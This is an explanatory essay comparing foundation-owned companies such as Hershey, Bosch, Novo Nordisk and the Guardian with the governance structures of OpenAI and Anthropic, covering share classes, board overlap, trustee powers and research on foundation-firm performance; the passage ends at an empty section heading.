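# Foundation-owned companies as models for frontier AI developers, and where the comparison fails

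## How a foundation controls a company: Hershey, Bosch, Novo Nordisk and the Guardian

An enterprise foundation holds a controlling stake in a business and has no owners of its own. Foundations or trusts control businesses as varied as Hershey, the American chocolate maker; Bosch, the German engineering group; Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and weight-loss drugs; and the company that publishes the Guardian newspaper in Britain. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022), in *Enterprise Foundations*, list ten other names for the form, including "industrial foundation". Their definition requires the foundation to control the company, so it excludes a charity that a corporation creates and controls to give away some of its profits.

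Such foundations are rare. Thomsen (2026) very roughly estimates a worldwide total of 2,500 foundations and 4,300 companies. *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?*, where the estimate appears, is a Danish-language review of the research written for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary. The exception is Denmark, where foundation-owned companies account for more than 6% of employment, more than 30% of business research and development, and over half the value of the stock market. High taxes on private wealth once gave Danish founders a reason to donate their shares, and Danish law, unlike American law, let foundations keep control of a business.

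Artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn new interest to foundation control. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models, each let a body with a public mission choose all or most of the directors while investors supply most of the money. Kurie's *From Chocolate to ChatGPT* compares OpenAI with Hershey and says its closest structural relatives are among the foundations of northern Europe. Several of those older companies have lasted for generations under foundation control, which makes them attractive precedents. How well they apply to a young company building a new technology depends on why they lasted.

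### Votes, capital and the chain from charter to management

An ordinary share carries voting rights, chiefly to elect the board of directors, and economic rights to a portion of the dividends and of the proceeds if someone buys the company. In most companies the two go together, so an investor who owns a quarter of the shares casts a quarter of the votes, but many foundation-owned companies separate them.

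Foundations usually control a company through a second class of shares. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) describes how Danish foundations traditionally kept A shares with many votes each and sold B shares with few votes to outside investors. If a foundation holds 28 of a company's 100 shares with ten votes each, and outsiders hold the other 72 with one vote each, the foundation has 280 of the 352 votes. That is just under 80% of the votes with 28% of the capital, roughly the proportions at Hershey.

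A foundation's control of a company starts with its charter and depends on more than holding the votes. The founder writes the charter, which sets the foundation's purpose. Most charters combine a business goal, preserving and developing the company, with a charitable one, such as research or education, funded by the company's dividends. The gift of shares is irrevocable, so the founder's heirs cannot sell them.

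The foundation's board owes its duty to the foundation and the goals in its charter. The foundation has no shareholders who could dismiss the board's members. Most boards choose their own successors, but at some foundations the founding family or a learned academy appoints members. The board uses the foundation's votes to elect the company's directors, together with any minority investors. Those directors supervise the managers who run the business day to day.

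Foundations differ in how far down this chain they intervene. At a minimum, Thomsen writes, they appoint directors and ratify major decisions about mergers and capital. Typically they also want to approve the overall strategy and the choice of chief executive. The overlap between the foundation's board and the company's ranges from complete to none. If the two boards are identical, no one on the foundation's board can look at the company from outside.

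Hershey has few counterparts in the United States because in 1969 Congress limited a private foundation, together with people connected to it, to 20% of a company's voting stock. A foundation above the limit faces a tax of 10% of the excess holding, and then a tax of 200% if it still does not sell. The charitable trust that owns Hershey is exempt because its holding predates the rule, according to Kurie. But American nonprofits that are not private foundations face few restrictions on controlling a business, as Eldar and Ørberg point out in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*.

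### Four companies, four arrangements

| Company | Who holds the votes | Who holds the capital | Listed on a stock exchange? | What the foundation or trust is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | Hershey Trust, roughly 80% | Hershey Trust, about 28%; outside shareholders hold the rest | Yes, since 1927 | Funding the Milton Hershey School, a free residential school for children from low-income families |
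| Bosch | Mainly a separate partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand | Almost all with a charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, which has no votes | No | The charity spends its income on public-benefit work; the partnership acts as the controlling owner |
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation, with a majority through A shares that its subsidiary Novo Holdings owns | Novo Holdings has a minority; outside investors hold most of the capital through B shares | Yes, the B shares | Giving the company a stable owner, and making grants, above all for science |
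| The Guardian (Guardian Media Group) | Scott Trust, all | Scott Trust, all | No | Securing the newspaper's financial and editorial independence |

The Guardian has the simplest arrangement. The Scott Trust owns the whole publishing company, so no outside shareholder has a claim on its profits or a say in its board. The trust doesn't have to negotiate with investors to keep control, but the publisher cannot sell shares to the public without changing the arrangement.

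Bosch went furthest in separating money from control. A charity receives nearly all of the dividends but cannot vote, and the votes belong to a partnership with almost no claim on the profits. Thomsen suspects that the founder's successors split the two for tax reasons. Baden-Württemberg, the German state where Bosch has its headquarters, exempts foundations from tax only if they stay out of managing their companies, so the successors needed another body to exercise the owner's powers. The split means that the people who choose Bosch's directors do not depend on its next dividend to fund grants.

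Hershey and Novo Nordisk both combine a controlling foundation with outside shareholders, which makes them the closer comparison for a company that has to raise money. Novo Nordisk's foundation owns Novo Holdings, which in turn owns the high-vote shares, while Hershey's trust holds its shares directly. Kurie notes that nothing obliges Hershey's trustees to keep control of the company, and in 2002 they tried to sell.

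The table's last column obscures a difference that will matter for AI developers. The Hershey Trust needs the chocolate company to earn money for a school, while the Scott Trust needs the Guardian itself to be a certain kind of newspaper. Eldar and Ørberg base their whole analysis on this distinction and class Novo Nordisk with the companies that exist to produce income.

### How foundation-owned companies perform

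Economists had good reasons to expect this form of ownership to fail. A foundation's board members don't grow richer when the company does well, so they have little personal incentive to press managers on costs. No raider can buy the company and replace a poor chief executive. The foundation often keeps most of its wealth in one business instead of spreading its risk, and it may refuse to let the company issue new shares for fear of losing control. Hwang and Lund (2026) start from the same puzzle in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, writing that leading theories cannot explain why nonprofit-controlled businesses survive in industries as different as brewing and AI.

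Defenders answer that a company whose owner cannot pocket the profits has less to gain from cheating customers who cannot judge the product, which is an advantage in medicine. They add that employees and lenders have reason to believe promises from an owner that will still be there in fifty years, and that directors may care about the institution apart from their legal duty to it. These mechanisms are plausible, but the case for foundation ownership rests mainly on how foundation-owned companies have performed.

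Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School, who has written or co-written much of the research on foundation ownership, compared foundation-owned companies with family-owned and investor-owned ones in a sample from Denmark's 300 largest non-financial companies between 1982 and 1992. He found no significant difference in return on assets (profit as a share of everything the company owns), return on equity or sales growth. Thomsen and Caspar Rose later studied 171 companies on the Copenhagen exchange from 1996 to 1999, including 20 controlled by foundations, and found that the foundation-owned companies were about as efficient as the rest.

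Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar at Yale, and Thomsen found more mixed results in 2013, when they compared Danish and Swedish foundation-controlled companies with listed Nordic companies for the years 2003 to 2009. The listed foundation-owned companies had higher returns on assets and higher market values than their peers, but the unlisted ones did worse than listed companies of the same size and industry. Christa Børsting and colleagues studied all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012 and found a similar divide by size, with large ones outperforming other large companies and small ones underperforming other small companies. The averages that defenders quote therefore depend heavily on a few very big firms. According to Thomsen's 2026 review, about 100 large foundations account for more than 95% of the economic activity of all Danish enterprise foundations.

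*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) is the broadest international comparison. It covers 296 listed companies, 97 of them foundation-owned, from 2001 to 2020. Schröder and Thomsen counted a company as foundation-owned if a foundation was its largest owner and held at least 20% of the votes. They excluded banks and utilities, and matched each foundation-owned company with others of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies earned an average return on assets of 12.1%, against 10% for the others. Their Tobin's q, which compares what investors think a company is worth with the book value of its assets, was also higher, at 1.63 against 1.32. The gap in return on assets was between 2.4 and 2.8 percentage points after adjusting for size, debt, age and other differences.

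Schröder and Thomsen found that the advantage was larger in the life sciences, which fits the argument about customers who cannot judge quality. They also found that unlisted foundation-owned companies were more profitable than listed ones. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the 2013 Nordic results, although the comparison groups differ, and this is a reason not to treat any single number here as settled.

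German studies are less favourable. Draheim and Franke, at the University of Konstanz, found that foundation-owned companies had lower returns on equity than similar firms, perhaps because they employ more people and borrow less. Ann-Kristin Achleitner and colleagues looked at how share prices moved when foundations changed their stakes in listed German companies. Prices rose on 22 announcements that a foundation was reducing its holding, and did not fall significantly on 30 announcements of an increase.

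The evidence on debt and survival is stronger. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 Danish foundation-owned firms with roughly 50,000 other firms a year from 2003 to 2012. Equity made up 52% of the foundation-owned firms' assets and 42% of the others', so they relied less on borrowed money. The difference was smaller among large firms (8 percentage points) and in comparison with family firms (6 points).

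The same study estimated that foundation-owned firms had a 30% chance of lasting beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other firms. Part of that gap arises because the study counted a firm as gone if it closed for any reason, including bankruptcy, merger or takeover. A foundation whose charter commits it to keeping the company will rarely sell, so the company counts as surviving even when a sale would have been sensible. The difference in yearly closures between foundation-owned and family firms, whose owners are also reluctant to sell, was not statistically significant.

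Foundation-owned companies fall behind on growth. Børsting and colleagues found that the Danish ones grew by an average of 4.8% a year between 2000 and 2012, compared with 6.7% for other firms. Over twelve years, a company growing at the slower rate becomes about three-quarters larger, while one growing at the faster rate more than doubles in size. Jörn Block and Reza Fathollahi also found slower sales growth in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but employment did not grow more slowly. In a 2026 review, Thomsen names limited access to equity as the model's chief weakness, because foundations that want to keep control hesitate to issue shares or borrow heavily for large acquisitions. A chocolate maker can tolerate this, but it would be a much greater disadvantage in an industry where whoever spends most can pull ahead.

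### What selection does to these results

Foundations tend to receive established, successful companies, because a failing company is not worth donating and most founders wait until they are old or leave their shares in a will. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that the transfer might typically come some 30 years after a company's start. By then the weak companies have closed or been sold, so they are never counted as foundation-owned, while the comparison group includes firms that failed young.

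Thomsen and colleagues tried to deal with this by looking separately at firms that had already reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, 80% of the ordinary firms had gone, but only 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This comparison excludes early failures, but it can't correct for the founder's judgment about which company was sound enough to give away.

Schröder and Thomsen argue that the effect of selection should fade with time. Foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and unusually high profits tend to fade within about five years, so a founder's good choice decades ago should not explain high returns today. They also found the strongest results among foundations that had been in control for more than 45 years. But that finding could also reflect survivorship bias, because this group includes only companies that stayed listed and under the same foundation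 for that long. Among the younger foundations, the half of the sample most relevant to new companies, the difference in return on assets was not significant.

Johan Kuhn and Thomsen came closer to measuring cause by comparing firms that switched to foundation ownership with similar firms that did not, before and after the change. They found no significant effect on performance in either direction. This is reassuring for founders who fear that a foundation will ruin their company, but it does not support the claim that foundation control makes a company succeed.

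The foundation-owned firms in Schröder and Thomsen's sample were 68 years old on average, against 51 for the comparison group, and a large share were manufacturers. Eldar and Ørberg describe the European income-producing companies as largely companies with strong consumer brands or drug makers with patents, whose earnings hold up in bad years. Such companies can pay for most of their expansion out of their own profits, which Thomsen and colleagues treat as a condition of the model. They write that foundation ownership does not suit every company, and they advise against imposing it by law.

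In a 2026 review, Thomsen estimates that research on enterprise foundations amounts to less than 1% of the research on other types of owner, and recommends treating it with caution. Enterprise foundations, including the Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations, fund much of this research. That does not make the findings wrong, and Schröder and Thomsen disclaim any universal causal effect. The findings suggest that a mature, profitable company can pass to a foundation and stay competitive, though it may grow more slowly.

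### Board rules that people draw from these companies

Performance varies widely among foundation-owned companies, so lawyers and economists have looked for the rules that separate good foundation owners from bad ones. The most developed set is the European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a template that national legislators can adopt in whole or in part. Thomsen helped draft it. Five rules come up most often in discussions of the model, and some have stronger evidence behind them than others.

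- The foundation's board and the company's board should overlap only in part. Hansmann and Thomsen coined the term "managerial distance" for the degree to which the two are separate, and the Model Law would require foundation boards to be independent of their companies to some extent. Complete separation is not the aim either. According to Thomsen's 2026 review, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, showed that the best-run foundations place representatives on the company's board, and that this goes with higher profitability. The Dutch retailer Ahold is a warning about the opposite arrangement. A foundation of a type that company managers effectively control, or at least influence, held 63% of Ahold's votes, and this structure played a part in the company's accounting scandal.

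- Some directors should come from outside, with no ties to the company, its managers or the founding family. Kuhn and Thomsen found that board independence went with better results among foundation-owned firms, as it does in other firms. Who appoints the directors seems to matter less. Danish foundations whose boards choose their own members did no worse than those with outside appointers, and possibly better. In Italy, where local politicians dominate the boards of foundations that own banks, those banks had more bad loans and less capital. The Model Law adds protections against self-dealing: disinterested board members must approve transactions between a director and the company, and foundation directors who also serve on the company's board receive a fixed fee.

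- Board members should serve for limited terms. The argument is easy to see, since a board that elects itself and answers to no shareholder has no other regular occasion for change. None of the performance studies above tests it, though. If anything, the companies they describe are known for continuity, and Thomsen's 2018 review counts the slow turnover of managers and board members among their strengths.

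- The foundation should pay out its income for its charitable purpose. Congress worried in 1969 that foundation managers would become so absorbed in running a business that they would neglect the charity. A duty to distribute guards against that, and it also gives the foundation's board a yearly reason to ask what the company is earning. The largest Danish enterprise foundations gave about 20 billion kroner to public-benefit causes in 2024, or roughly 1% of their assets. The rule suits a foundation that controls a company for income. It fits less well where the company's own conduct is the mission, because there, as Eldar and Ørberg observe, the nonprofit would normally reinvest the profits.

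- A public authority should supervise the foundation. In Denmark a government agency must approve changes to the charter and any extraordinary business decision that might endanger the foundation's purpose. It can demand information, send in an outside auditor or lawyer, and in the last resort replace the board, which it rarely does. Pennsylvania's attorney general has oversight of the Hershey Trust as a charity. The Model Law would let each country choose between a court and an agency, provided that the supervisor understands business. The Danish agency's remit has a firm limit, however: it checks whether a foundation obeys the law and its own charter, and it cannot overrule a business decision because the decision is unwise.

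## How control is arranged at OpenAI and Anthropic

The foundations that control Hershey and Novo Nordisk get their votes from shares that also pay dividends. OpenAI and Anthropic instead each created a special class of stock for choosing directors and gave it to a body with a public mission. At OpenAI this body is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which also owns a large part of the company. At Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI's arrangement dates from October 2025, and Anthropic's took its present form shortly before the company listed on the stock exchange in November 2026.

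### OpenAI from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is still to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the organization added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to expand and deploy its research.

Investors in the subsidiary accepted a cap on their returns. With a cap of 100 times, for example, someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $100 million, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above that. The nonprofit also controlled the subsidiary's management, put its mission ahead of profit and reserved the right to govern any AGI that OpenAI built. It therefore controlled the subsidiary more closely than most Danish foundations control their companies.

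In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the company. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would hold a minority stake, reportedly worth about $30 billion, and spend its money on health care, education and science. Without control of the company, the nonprofit would no longer have met Thomsen and Kavadis's definition of an enterprise foundation.

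The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit as a charity, negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed the original plan, lists 20 concessions the two offices obtained before they agreed not to object. The nonprofit kept control, but the restructuring removed the profit caps.

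OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a PBC with the same mission. OpenAI calls the change a recapitalisation because it replaced the investors' capped claims with conventional shares. The mission kept full priority only on safety and security issues, where OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other issues, they balance the two. Not For Private Gain criticises the lack of full priority for the mission on issues such as lobbying.

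### What the OpenAI Foundation holds

The Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group's shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, still gave the Foundation's stake as 26% in November 2026, but that is the figure at closing, and any new shares OpenAI has sold since would have diluted it.

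The Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group has grown in value. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's latest tax filing. On 31 December 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI Group and rights to further shares valued at $26.8 billion, which together make up the $167 billion. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the equity stake at close to $200 billion.

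The rights to further shares are apparently a warrant that the Foundation received in the recapitalisation, which lets it obtain shares later on terms fixed in advance. The warrant pays out if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and it pays more the further the price exceeds that level. Since $130 billion for 26% implies a company worth $500 billion, OpenAI Group would have to be worth roughly $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. But by OpenAI's account, the payoff depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so early growth that doesn't last would not increase it.

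The Foundation's control comes from a separate security, the Class N common stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds Class N, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines
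- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock, or create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for certain shares that it issues in acquisitions
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N

None of these rights depends on how many ordinary shares the Foundation owns. It could sell its whole equity stake and still choose the board, as Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) warn prospective investors in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Hershey's trust could not, because its votes belong to the shares it would be selling. Issuing new shares doesn't dilute Class N either, so OpenAI can raise money from investors without the Foundation losing control.

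Selling its shares would still weaken the Foundation in one respect. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share counts equally and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. If the Foundation had sold its shares, two-thirds of all shares would be enough. In either case, the Foundation would appoint the replacements.

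Public descriptions have been unclear about whether the Foundation alone can remove directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that, according to the Delaware attorney general's announcement, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint and remove directors. The California memorandum makes only the power to appoint exclusive.

The Foundation doesn't have to keep Class N, just as Hershey's trustees don't have to keep the chocolate company. The Foundation's board decides, but it must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission or a material reduction in the Class N rights. Danish foundations face a stricter rule, since a government agency has to approve changes to their charters. The California attorney general has time to study a plan but would probably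 have to go to court to stop it.

### Two boards with mostly the same directors

The Foundation's directors decide how it uses its powers. In June 2026, seven of the eight also sat on OpenAI Group's board, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model.

In July OpenAI added two bankers to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). David Vélez runs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, and Robin Vince runs the American bank BNY. Not For Private Gain points out that both banks are prominent OpenAI customers with profiles on its website, which may create a conflict of interest.

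Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. If no one has left since June, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, which the Foundation controls.

Christiano was appointed shortly before the end of the year that the memorandum allowed, counting from the recapitalisation, for OpenAI to have a second director who, like Kolter, served only on the Foundation's board. The memorandum specified a "current" director, which suggests that someone with seats on both boards would give one up, and OpenAI itself said that a director would "transition". OpenAI instead recruited a newcomer. The Foundation now has two directors who serve only on its board, but the number of people with seats on both boards has risen from seven to nine.

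OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and Hansmann and Thomsen's case for partly shared boards gives it some support. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards, so the Foundation keeps very little distance from the company. These directors must attend annual training on their separate duties, which seems a modest safeguard given the sums involved. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

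The Foundation also seems to have few people of its own to check on the company, even though the memorandum entitles it to staff and other resources from OpenAI Group without charge. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. The Foundation had hired people for grantmaking but had not yet appointed a chief executive.

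California's attorney general provides some outside supervision. Senior OpenAI Group staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees twice a year. Bracy and Aguilar write that the office confirmed to them it is investigating OpenAI.

OpenAI has not yet gone public, although it had filed initial paperwork by July 2026. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). A month later, Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

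The memorandum has no clause that ends Class N when OpenAI goes public. Not For Private Gain has nevertheless asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's rights will continue after the listing. One critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement in the event that the structure hindered a good valuation. OpenAI could not end the memorandum alone, because termination requires both sides' written consent.

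### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic is also a PBC, but no charity controls it. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
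| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

Anthropic's Class N has nothing in common with OpenAI's stock of the same name, which is the Foundation's means of control.

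The LTBT elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in general votes, so in practice the founders choose them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the original 2023 design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and this would rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money.

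Anthropic chose the first trustees. Sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive, and each trustee serves a one-year term. Trustees can request information and resources from Anthropic, which may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

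One of the five seats on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) was empty in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support this view, and they will probably rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them about technical questions.

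The founders' Class F share is newer than the trust. Anthropic sought shareholders' approval for it while preparing to list, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Special voting stock is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg. But founders keeping such stock does not fit the foundation model, in which the founder permanently gives away the controlling shares.

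Class F keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and the founders' Class A shares together make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would still keep their voting majority. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

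The share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect three directors, and the LTBT, whose share has no expiry date, would still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and the LTBT to take over only when enough of them have left.

Until then, the founders and the LTBT can each block some of the largest decisions. Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger or a change to the company's charter. The directors whom the LTBT elected could stop a sale of Anthropic in the board vote, and the founders could stop it in the shareholder vote. The LTBT has no vote on mergers or charter changes, so it depends on its directors to resist a sale it opposes.

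### Who can change or override the LTBT

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the LTBT's powers under the 2023 rules. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders. They could also agree on one with Anthropic's directors, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. A supermajority of shareholders could also act without the trustees, which Morley and colleagues call "a kind of failsafe" for investors. The required supermajority would grow as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and its technology became more powerful.

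Longterm Wiki's entry *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives 75% of voting power, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred stock, as one threshold that applied until November 2025. An alternative required majorities of the founders' shares and the preferred shares.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early essay criticizing this override, objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. The objection had some merit. A 75% vote is hard to assemble, but investors might have managed it if enough of them agreed that the trustees were destroying the company's value. In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune still wrote that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement.

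After a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) if the employees join them. The founders' 50.1% is not enough alone because it does not extend to the directors the LTBT elects. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties.

| | 2023 rules | After the 2026 listing |
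|---|---|---|
| Who can override the trustees | A supermajority of shareholders, with a threshold that rises over time | The founders together with the employees |
| Who can protect the trustees by refusing | A large enough minority of shareholders | Either the founders or the employees |

This gives the trustees better protection against outside investors. Class A shareholders have at most 49.9% of general votes, so they could not reach the old 75% threshold even if they all agreed. But the trustees are more exposed in a dispute with the company's own people. If the LTBT's directors delayed a profitable model over management's objections, the people able to overrule the trust would be those who had built the model, and many of them own stock that would lose value because of the delay. They may also care more about the mission than an outside investor would, which could make them less willing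 to overrule the trust.

### Neither company fits the standard model

At a typical foundation-owned company, one body has a large economic stake, most of the votes and enough separation from management to judge it. OpenAI and Anthropic each have some of these features.

| | Hershey | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling body's share of the capital | About 28% | 26% in October 2025, plus a warrant | None |
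| Directors it can choose | All, through roughly 80% of the votes | All, through Class N | Four of seven, through Class T |
| Main rival source of power | Outside shareholders, with about 20% of the votes | Shareholders, who can remove some directors | Founders, with 50.1% of general votes |
| Who can enforce its duties | Pennsylvania's attorney general | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Anthropic itself and groups of long-standing shareholders |

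OpenAI's formal structure is much like Hershey's. The Foundation has a similar share of the capital and firmer control of the board, since it would keep its Class N shares even if it sold the rest. The biggest difference is that nine people vote on both the Foundation's board and OpenAI Group's, so they would be judging themselves if the Foundation's board had to decide whether the Group's board was doing well. Kolter and Christiano are the only Foundation directors without a vote on both boards.

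Anthropic most closely resembles Bosch, which also separates control from profit. Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) gain nothing when the share price rises, so they should find it easier to accept a costly decision. But Bosch's partnership holds most of the votes, while the LTBT shares power with seven founders. Bosch's profits go mainly to a charity, while Anthropic's belong to its investors. Anthropic has placed about 5% of its shares in its own Public Benefit Fund, but those Class N shares carry no ordinary vote.

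In a paper Fortune covered in June 2026, scholars considered Anthropic the better model of the two but did not think it had resolved the conflict between mission and profit. Their comparison predates the Class F share. Anthropic still has the more independent controlling body, but its founders can now outvote every other shareholder. OpenAI's Foundation has no such rival for control, and its weakness is that so few of its directors are from outside the company.

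## What the controlling body is meant to protect

Eldar and Ørberg distinguish between controlling a company for its income and controlling it for its conduct. Hershey's trustees fall in the first group because they need the chocolate company's profits to run a school. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) falls in the second, since it is meant to hold Anthropic to its stated purpose. Most of the long-lived companies that people cite as precedents for AI developers are in the first group with Hershey.

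### Two reasons to control a company

In the income model, a charity controls a company to pay for work that may have nothing to do with the company's products. The company tries to earn as much as any competitor would. A broad portfolio of shares would be a less risky source of income than a single business. Eldar and Ørberg argue that control has a compensating advantage, because a controlling owner can decide when the company pays dividends, which an ordinary investor cannot do. This matters in a recession, when dividends and donations tend to fall together.

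Under this model, a charity can reasonably sell the company if the money would do more good elsewhere. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, once owned the drug maker Wellcome plc. Its trustees struggled to fund both grants and the company's research, and in 1995 they sold their remaining shares to a rival, Glaxo. The Novo Nordisk Foundation came under similar pressure in the 1990s and 2000s but refused to give up control, and Novo Nordisk went on to develop the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. Eldar and Ørberg treat both decisions as ways of securing long-term income.

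The main danger in the income model is that the money never reaches the people it should help. Managers may keep the profits in the company to expand it, or the charity may collect dividends without spending them. A Danish government survey found that 64.4% of enterprise foundations made no distributions in 1982. One Danish company paid only 6% of its surplus to the foundation that owned it, and only half of that went to the foundation's purposes. Regulators in Denmark and Britain now enforce reasonable payouts, and American private foundations must distribute at least 5% of their assets a year, so Eldar and Ørberg think charities seldom hoard money today.

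In the mission model, a nonprofit controls a company so that the company itself does something useful that profit-seeking owners would neglect. The nonprofit doesn't need dividends and may have no claim on profits. At Cafédirect, a British fair-trade coffee company, a nonprofit holds a special share that lets it veto changes that would compromise the company's mission. At Triodos, a Dutch ethical bank, a foundation holds all the votes while investors hold receipts for the shares. Anthropic's trust is more like these two than like the Hershey Trust.

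The danger here is that the company abandons its purpose but keeps the benefits of having one, such as tax-deductible donations or customers who pay extra. How easy this is to detect depends on the purpose. Greyston, an American bakery, hires people without interviews or background checks, and an inspector could confirm that from its records. The goal of safer AI has no identifiable group of recipients and no agreed measure, and Eldar and Ørberg doubt that certification would work for it.

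The distinction also weakens a common argument based on the older companies. Hwang and Lund, like the economist Colin Mayer, see nonprofit control in general as a more purposeful way to run a business. Eldar and Ørberg reply that IKEA and Carlsberg, which foundations control to earn income, do not clearly treat workers or the environment better than Target or Heineken do. Their evidence is thin, consisting of similar climate pledges and employee ratings on Glassdoor, where IKEA scores 3.8 to Target's 3.6 and Carlsberg scores 3.7 to Heineken's 4.3.

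Schröder and Thomsen have found that foundation-controlled companies tend to get high environmental and social scores, but critics question how consistent such scores are. The dispute is unresolved, and the studies of profitability and survival cannot settle it, because a company can be profitable and long-lived without keeping to any social purpose.

### Independence from investors

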